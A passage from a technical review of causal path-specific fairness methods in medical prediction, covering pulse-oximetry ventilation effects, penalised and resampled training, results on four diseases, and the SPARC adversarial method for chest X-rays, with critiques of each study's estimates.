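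Another option is to select variables by more than their link to the outcome. *Non-linear Mediation Analysis with High-dimensional Mediators whose Causal Structure is Unknown* (2020) uses *double selection*, which in its usual form keeps a variable if it predicts either the outcome or the exposure under study. If the exposure is group membership, this would restore W₂ in the example above. But W₂ differs by 2 units between the groups, so restoring it also brings back the poor overlap that selection was meant to fix.

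### A pathway through pulse oximeters

*Path-specific effects for pulse-oximetry guided decisions in critical care* uses a shorter record and studies a more specific pathway. A pulse oximeter estimates blood oxygen by shining light through the skin, and it tends to overestimate it in people with dark skin. A doctor who trusts the reading may miss that a patient needs help breathing. The researchers asked whether these errors affect how often, and for how long, intensive-care patients receive invasive ventilation, in which a machine breathes for the patient through a tube.

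They set A = 1 for Black patients and A = 0 for White patients. The confounders Z are age, gender and two scores of the patient's health before intensive care. There are two sets of mediators:

- W contains measurements after admission, such as temperature, breathing rate and laboratory results.
- D contains the oximeter reading, the more accurate oxygen level from a blood sample, and the difference between the two.

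The effect through D alone is

E[Y(1)] − E[Y(1, D(0, W(1)))].

The second average describes Black patients who keep their own values of W but have the oxygen measurements they would have had if they were White. To estimate it, an analyst takes the values of W found among Black patients, finds the oxygen measurements of White patients with the same W and Z, and looks up how often doctors ventilated Black patients with those values of W, Z and oxygen.

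The pathway covers more than device error because D includes the true oxygen level. The effect therefore also contains any racial difference in patients' actual oxygen that W and Z don't explain. The researchers also prove that the effect can't be identified from the data if a hidden variable influences both W and D. Lung damage that the admission scores don't capture could easily be such a variable, since it would change both a patient's breathing rate and oxygen level.

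### The estimator and its guarantee

The paper's doubly robust estimator uses one regression and one set of weights in each of the calculation's three steps. Its remaining error includes the sum of three products, one per step, of the regression's error and the weights' error.

They also *self-normalise* the weights, which means dividing each set by its average. In theory that average is 1, but in a small sample a few huge weights can push it well above that. In simulations with 1,000 to 32,000 people, self-normalising made the estimates much less variable. It made almost no difference when the variables were simple enough for the weights to be accurate without it. Self-normalisation can shrink weights that are too large, but it can't make up for a lack of comparable patients.

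The study's main theoretical result is a guarantee for finite samples. Let φ be the score that the estimator averages, L the number of folds and n the number of people. Apart from the three products, the error in the mixed average is, with probability greater than 1 − ε, at most

√(2L / (εn)) × (ρ + r),

where ρ is the standard deviation of the true scores and r measures how far the estimated scores are from the true ones.

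The bound shows what the error depends on, but it's too loose to certify small effects. The researchers used five folds, and their larger dataset has 37,250 admissions, so the factor in front is 0.073 at 95% confidence. Even if ρ were only 0.5 and r were zero, the bound for a ventilation rate would be 3.7 percentage points, or 10 points with their smaller dataset of 4,897 admissions. The theorem also doesn't limit the three products, which depend on how well the models fit and could be large for a record with hundreds of entries.

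### What the hospital records showed

The larger dataset, eICU, covers hospitals across the continental United States, while MIMIC-IV covers one hospital in Boston. The table shows the estimated effect of race on ventilation through the oxygen measurements. A positive number means more or longer ventilation for Black patients.

| Outcome | eICU | MIMIC-IV |
|---|---|---|
| Share of patients ventilated | −0.34 points (−0.35 to −0.32) | −0.46 points (−0.51 to −0.41) |
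| Duration of ventilation | 0.8 hours (0.7 to 0.9) | 7.4 hours (7.2 to 7.7) |

The pathway made little difference to whether doctors ventilated a patient. It had a larger estimated effect on how long ventilation lasted, especially in Boston. The indirect effect as a whole accounted for most of the overall racial difference, and the direct effect had opposite signs in the two datasets.

The researchers also calculated what they would have found if they had ignored W, as earlier studies did. The apparent effect through the oxygen measurements could then become larger or even change direction. As in mediator selection, if an analyst leaves out part of the record, its influence is wrongly attributed to another pathway.

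The intervals are surprisingly narrow for samples of this size. The researchers re-estimated each effect on 500 resampled datasets and reported the mean. If the intervals describe the precision of that mean rather than the spread of the 500 estimates, the usual confidence intervals would be about 22 (√500) times as wide. The Boston interval for duration would then run from roughly 2 to 13 hours, and the other three effects would be hard to distinguish from zero.

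The study also provides little evidence about records with hundreds of variables. Its simulated W had only 10 dimensions, which the researchers chose to resemble their hospital data. They had kept the real record short by reducing each patient's series of readings to an average that gives the most recent readings more weight. This is also dimension reduction, but it relies on medical judgement about what matters, which a reader can examine and dispute. That judgement can't be applied to the 768 unlabelled numbers that a neural network produces.

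### What more data can and can't fix

If the assumptions of the standard fairness model hold, average pathway effects are identified, so a larger sample brings the estimates closer to the truth, but it can't do the same for an individual's counterfactual. In the simulations with 750 mediators, increasing the sample size tenfold reduced the error in the estimated direct effect from 79% to 32%.

Even when these effects are identifiable, they can still be hard to estimate. If the error kept falling at that rate, reaching 5% would take about 12 million people, more than twice the number of patients in the medical centre's records. This is a rough extrapolation from one simulated system, and selecting mediators could greatly reduce the number needed. But selection could also give an auditor a precise estimate of the wrong effect, as with 1,250 mediators.

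## Training models to remove unfair pathway effects

A developer who finds an unfair pathway effect in a model can retrain the model to remove it. Pathway effects are easier to measure in a model than in the decisions of doctors or lenders, because the developer can run the model on any input. For example, to find the direct effect of sex on heart attack predictions, the developer can switch the sex entry in women's records and average the changes in prediction, without needing men with similar records. If the women's confounders differ from the whole population's, the developer has to weight the average.

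### Penalising an effect during training

Plečko and Bareinboim (2024), in *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs*, train a neural network to minimise

prediction error + λ × (sum over the effects of (effect on the prediction − target)²).

The target for an unfair effect is zero. For a permitted effect, the target is its estimated size in the data, so that training doesn't enlarge it. Any error in that estimate carries over to the model.

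One way to choose the weight λ is to start with a wide range, train a model at its midpoint, and test on held-out data whether any effect misses its target. If one does, the search continues in the upper half of the range, and otherwise in the lower half. This procedure favours weak penalties when held-out data are scarce. If the standard error of an effect is 0.03, a test at the 5% level will more often than not accept a model whose true effect misses its target by 0.05.

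Removing some pathways reduces accuracy more than removing others. In the linear example W = 3A + e and Y = 2A + 0.5W, suppose the groups are equally large and e has a variance of 1. A model that uses both A and W predicts Y exactly, and its average predictions for the two groups differ by 3.5. Removing the direct effect raises the mean squared error from 0 to 1 and cuts the gap to 1.5. If the indirect effect is removed too, a linear model can only make a constant prediction, and the error rises to 3.31. The second step closes less of the gap but raises the error by more than twice as much, because it discards everything in W, including the part unrelated to the attribute.

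The predictor 0.5(W − 3A) equals 0.5e, so it keeps only the part of W that A does not cause, and it is counterfactually fair if the equations are right. Its direct effect of −1.5 and indirect effect of 1.5 cancel, but penalising each effect separately would still discourage this predictor. A developer who considers every pathway unfair should therefore penalise the total effect instead.

In census data on salaries, Plečko and Bareinboim found that removing the indirect effect of sex reduced accuracy the most, while removing the direct effect closed more of the gap for each unit of accuracy lost. *Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints* derives formulas for the most accurate predictor that satisfies a pathway constraint. The formulas express this predictor as an adjustment to the unconstrained one, so a developer may be able to start from an existing model.

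### Protecting the permitted pathways

Penalising only the direct effect can distort the permitted effects. In *Tuning Derivatives for Causal Fairness in Machine Learning*, Edström, Barros and colleagues (2026) simulated an outcome that depends on the protected attribute with a coefficient of −1 and on two permitted variables with coefficients of 1. Both permitted variables were correlated with the attribute. When they penalised only the direct effect, the attribute's coefficient rose to 0 as intended, but the other two fell to about 0.5 because the model used the permitted variables to recover part of the attribute's influence.

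Their remedy, *fair tuning*, has three steps:

1. Train an ordinary model.
2. Make a copy, and measure how sensitive its prediction is to small changes in each input.
3. Train the copy further, penalising any sensitivity to the protected attribute and any change in its sensitivity to the permitted variables.

The remedy can fully succeed only if a permitted variable has the same effect on the outcome for every value of the protected attribute. If chest pain adds 10 points to a man's risk of a heart attack and 4 to a woman's, no model can ignore sex and still give chest pain the right weight for both. This is probably true of heart attacks, since the concern about women's diagnoses is that their symptoms differ from men's. The developer then has to decide how much to compromise on ignoring sex and how much on weighting symptoms correctly.

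A test on the COMPAS data treated race, sex and age as protected variables, and prior offences and the charge as permitted ones. Fair tuning predicted reoffending about as well as a model with only the direct penalty. It preserved the influence of the permitted variables much better, but left slightly more direct influence from the protected ones. The test had only five inputs, so it provides little evidence about records with many variables.

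### Resampling and feature selection

Instead of adding a penalty, a developer can look for a distribution that limits the unfair effect but stays close to the original data, like Nabi and Shpitser's "fair world". *Learning Optimal Fair Policies* (2018) extends this approach from predictions to decision rules. In a version for prediction that they call *causally fair resampling*, Kashyap and colleagues estimate the unfair effect with inverse-probability weights, find the model parameters that minimise it, and average the predictions over the attribute and the mediators in the resulting fair distribution.

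Suppose a model gives a patient a risk of 8% if the sex entry is male and 4% if it is female, and the sexes are equally common. Averaging the two predictions gives 6% whichever sex is entered, which removes the direct effect of sex. Removing the indirect effect this way requires averaging over the medical record as well.

The simplest approach is to leave out inputs. Kashyap and colleagues tried three versions:

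- *Demographic unawareness* removes race and gender.
- *"Unbiased" selection* keeps the features whose averages differ least between the groups, measured in standard deviations.
- *Greedy selection* scores each feature on how much it helps the prediction and how much it differs between the groups, and keeps those with the best balance.

The last two judge each feature separately, so, like TabChange, they can miss small group differences that add up.

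### Four diseases and their target effects

Kashyap and colleagues tested these methods on four predictions. The first three are heart attacks in patients with ischaemic heart disease, lupus in patients with a related symptom or prescription, and type 2 diabetes in patients at risk of it. For these, they trained a logistic regression on the medical centre's records, with each patient's history condensed into 768 numbers. The fourth is schizophrenia in people who have been diagnosed with psychosis. It uses a transformer trained for this task, with 1,570 features from insurance records that cover 25 million people on Medicaid, the American public insurance programme for people with low incomes.

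The comparison is between men and women for heart attacks and lupus, and between Black and White patients for the other two. A positive direct effect means that being male or Black raises the probability of the outcome. "Model" here means the model without any fairness intervention.

| Disease | Direct effect, data | Direct effect, model | Size of indirect effect, data | Size of indirect effect, model |
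|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | 0.003 | 0.073 | 0.008 | 0.153 |
| Lupus | −0.002 | −0.038 | 0.000 | 0.012 |
| Diabetes | 0.014 | 0.033 | 0.005 | 0.059 |
| Schizophrenia | 0.018 | 0.120 | 0.017 | 0.015 |

The table gives only the size of the indirect effects because their direction is uncertain. By the researchers' definition, a positive value means that records typical of men or Black patients lower the predicted risk. They interpret the diabetes and schizophrenia results this way, but the positive heart attack result the opposite way. They also add the direct and indirect effects to get the total, although their definition requires subtraction.

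They chose which effects to remove by comparing the data with the model and considering what is known about each disease. They targeted both effects for heart attacks, which doctors underdiagnose in women, and for diabetes. For lupus they targeted the direct effect, partly because an experiment had found that doctors diagnose it less often in men than in women with identical symptoms. For schizophrenia, which doctors overdiagnose in Black patients, they mainly targeted the direct effect. They also targeted the spurious effect, which grew from −0.016 in the data to −0.069 in the model and may reflect unequal use of health care.

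Kashyap and colleagues conclude that the models exaggerate the effects in the data, but the two sets of numbers aren't on the same scale. They measured the effects in the data on actual diagnoses and the effects in the models on yes-or-no labels, which they made by choosing a cut-off for the predicted risk.

Suppose that 1% of women and 1.22% of men in a cohort have a heart attack, a gap of 0.002, and that a model predicts everyone's risk exactly. If the logarithm of risk is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 in both sexes and averages 0.2 higher in men, a cut-off that labels 40% of women as high-risk will label 48% of men as high-risk. The gap in labels is 0.08, although the model has added no bias. A much larger gap in a model's labels than in the data is therefore weak evidence of new bias. Comparing the gaps of different models is more informative, because they are all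 gaps in labels.

### Results for heart attacks

Kashyap and colleagues measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random scoring gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Heart attack model | AUROC | Direct effect | Size of indirect effect |
|---|---|---|---|
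| No intervention | 0.812 | 0.073 | 0.153 |
| Race and gender left out | 0.814 | 0.058 | 0.149 |
| Resampling | 0.808 | 0.007 | 0.107 |
| Greedy selection | 0.757 | −0.005 | 0.074 |
| "Unbiased" selection | 0.695 | −0.006 | 0.027 |
| Penalty on direct effect | 0.674 | −0.028 | 0.005 |
| Penalty on all effects | 0.663 | −0.032 | 0.029 |

Resampling removed the estimated direct effect and barely lowered AUROC, but it left an indirect effect of 0.107. The methods that further reduced the indirect effect ranked patients much less accurately.

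The second row reveals an error in the estimates. A model that doesn't receive a patient's sex has a direct effect of zero, but the estimate is 0.058, with an interval from 0.017 to 0.062. For lupus, leaving out race and gender appeared to more than double the direct effect, from −0.038 to −0.089. This is probably because the estimator used only some of the 768 numbers and counted the influence of the others as direct. Much of the 0.073 in the unconstrained model could be the same kind of error. Running each model with the sex entry switched would have avoided the problem.

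The conclusion that removing the direct effect reduces predictive performance only slightly still holds, because leaving out race and gender removes that effect by construction and gave an AUROC of 0.814. But leaving them out may change very few predictions, because other entries in the record, such as a prostate test, can stand in for sex. Longer records make this substitution easier.

A penalty on the direct effect reduced the AUROC to 0.674, far below that of the model without race and gender, which had no direct effect at all. The drop must therefore come from how the researchers trained or selected the penalised models, not from the fairness requirement itself. They chose among penalty strengths by weighing prediction error against the average size of the effects. A rule like this can favour a nearly useless model, since a model that gives everyone the same prediction has no effects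 along any pathway.

The same caution applies to the two non-causal methods in the study. A penalty for violating equalized odds gave AUROCs between 0.43 and 0.62 across the four diseases. A method that learns representations that exclude information about the attribute never exceeded 0.52. Kashyap and colleagues infer that such methods can't maintain reasonable performance on these tasks. But an AUROC of 0.43 is worse than guessing, which suggests that training failed.

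### Results for diabetes and schizophrenia

For diabetes, no method had both the highest AUROC and the smallest effects. Resampling had the highest AUROC, 0.743, with a direct effect of 0.020 and an indirect effect of 0.041. Penalizing all effects brought them to −0.011 and 0.009, neither clearly different from zero, but the AUROC was 0.689, about 7% lower than with resampling. Resampling improved both fairness and performance over the model without any intervention, which had an AUROC of 0.723. The original model was therefore not the best available, which makes it a poor baseline for measuring how much performance is lost by making a model fairer.

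Both interventions targeted the comparison between Black and White patients, and they had side effects for other patients. Those whose race was missing or recorded as "other" were no more likely than average to develop diabetes in the data, but both new models predicted it more often for them.

For schizophrenia, simple methods worked well.

| Schizophrenia model | AUROC | Direct effect | Size of indirect effect | Spurious effect |
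|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.759 | 0.120 | 0.015 | −0.069 |
| Race and gender left out | 0.756 | 0.014 | 0.037 | −0.066 |
| Greedy selection | 0.758 | −0.004 | 0.040 | −0.063 |
| "Unbiased" selection | 0.698 | 0.007 | 0.015 | −0.042 |
| Penalty on direct effect | 0.752 | −0.002 | 0.027 | −0.082 |
| Penalty on indirect effect | 0.755 | 0.177 | 0.025 | −0.051 |
| Penalty on spurious effect | 0.755 | 0.194 | 0.015 | −0.054 |

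Greedy selection removed the direct effect and lowered the AUROC by only 0.001. The estimates are also more believable here, because the model without race and gender has a direct effect close to zero, as it should. The unconstrained model therefore probably relied on race itself.

Some of the influence may have moved elsewhere. The estimated indirect effect rose from 0.015 to 0.040 with greedy selection, although the intervals overlap. The shift is clearer in the last two rows, where penalising only the indirect or only the spurious effect raised the direct effect by about half or more. Plečko and Bareinboim's full penalty is meant to prevent this by also setting targets for the permitted effects. A developer who penalises only one effect should check whether the others change.

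### Images and gene data

A chest X-ray has far more numbers than these medical records, and no single pixel has a clear meaning. Tian, He and colleagues (2024), in *SPARC*, a method they revised in 2026, avoid estimating counterfactual images. They use a causal graph in which the protected attribute affects the image X in two ways:

- Through disease: A → Y → X → Ŷ. They treat this pathway as legitimate, since some diseases are more common in one sex.
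- In other ways, such as through body shape: A → X → Ŷ. They call this the direct path and treat it as unfair.

The theorem says that the direct effect is zero if the image and the attribute are independent among people with the same label Y. The proof is short:

1. The direct effect changes how the image responds to the attribute, but keeps disease as common as it is in group 0. If nothing confounds these relationships, the effect equals the sum over all images x and labels y of

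   P(Ŷ | x) × [P(x | y, A = 1) − P(x | y, A = 0)] × P(y | A = 0).

2. If image and attribute are independent given the label, the two probabilities in the square brackets are equal, so every term is zero.

A second theorem shows that the same independence guarantees equalized odds. Tian and colleagues use equalized odds to monitor training, and the formula shows why this is reasonable. Summing over the images turns the term in square brackets into the difference between the groups' prediction rates at each label. Suppose a model detects pneumonia in 80% of ill men and 70% of ill women, and wrongly reports it in 10% of healthy men and 5% of healthy women. If 20% of women are ill, the direct effect of being male is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 5 = 6 percentage points. Equalized odds makes both differences zero, so in this graph it is enough to remove the direct effect. The method does not need counterfactuals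 because its only mediator is the label, which is in the training data.

SPARC uses adversarial training to approach independence. A *generator* adds a faint mask to each image, and a *discriminator* predicts the patient's sex from the masked image and the true diagnosis. The generator is trained to make these predictions fail while keeping the diagnosis accurate. An extra term in its objective rewards uncertain predictions, because a discriminator that is always wrong would still reveal everyone's sex. Once trained, the generator needs only the image, so a hospital doesn't have to supply a new patient's sex. But one discriminator's failure doesn't prove independence, since a stronger one might still detect traces of sex in the image.

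Tian and colleagues tested the method on three datasets, with sex as the protected attribute. In two of them, the task was to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays, about 370,000 in MIMIC-CXR and 224,000 in CheXpert. In the third, TCGA-LUAD, the task was to tell early-stage from late-stage lung cancer using patients' gene data. The detection gap is the difference between the sexes in the share of true cases that the model finds.

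| Data | AUROC, ordinary model | AUROC, SPARC | Detection gap, ordinary model | Detection gap, SPARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.639 | 0.621 | 5.1 points | 2.0 points |
| CheXpert | 0.659 | 0.650 | 5.1 points | 1.0 point |
| TCGA-LUAD | 0.986 | 0.982 | 3.6 points | 1.4 points |

SPARC had smaller gaps and higher AUROCs than the four other fairness methods in the comparison. However, the pneumonia models are weak with or without SPARC, so the gene data are better evidence that a model can keep a strong signal while the gap shrinks.

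No one knows the true direct effect in these datasets, so the researchers also ran a simulation. SPARC reduced the direct effect from 0.284 to 0.027 and kept most of the indirect effect (0.171 out of 0.182). A similar adversarial method that ignores pathways reduced the indirect effect to 0.061. But the simulated "image" was a single number, so this result doesn't show that the method removes the direct effect from real images.

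### When the label is biased

SPARC treats everything that reaches the prediction through the label as legitimate, which is dangerous when the label itself is biased. In Tian and colleagues' opening example, a commercial algorithm gave Black patients lower risk scores than equally sick White patients because it predicted the cost of their care instead of their medical need.

Suppose 30% of Black patients and 30% of White patients need extra care, and the label is high spending. All the White patients in need have high spending, but only 60% of the Black patients in need do, because the others have less access to care. Nobody else has high spending. A model that predicts the label perfectly satisfies equalized odds and has zero direct effect under SPARC's definition, but it misses 40% of the Black patients who need care.

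Enforcing independence can remove the evidence of unmet need. Among patients with low spending, about 15% of Black patients and no White patients are ill. If the illness shows on scans, its signs help identify a patient as Black, so training pushes the generator to remove them.

The pneumonia labels could have a milder form of this problem. Software extracted CheXpert's labels from radiologists' reports, so if radiologists miss pneumonia more often in one sex, the labels contain the same error and SPARC does not remove it.

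Biased labels also affect how much accuracy a model appears to lose when it is made fairer in Kashyap and colleagues' study, which measured AUROC against recorded diagnoses. If doctors miss some heart attacks in women, a model that correctly gives those women a high risk gets a lower AUROC. Part of the fall from 0.812 to 0.757 under greedy selection could therefore reflect better prediction of actual heart attacks. To find out, researchers would need an outcome that doesn't depend on which patients doctors decide to investigate, such as the results of a test given to everyone in a random sample.
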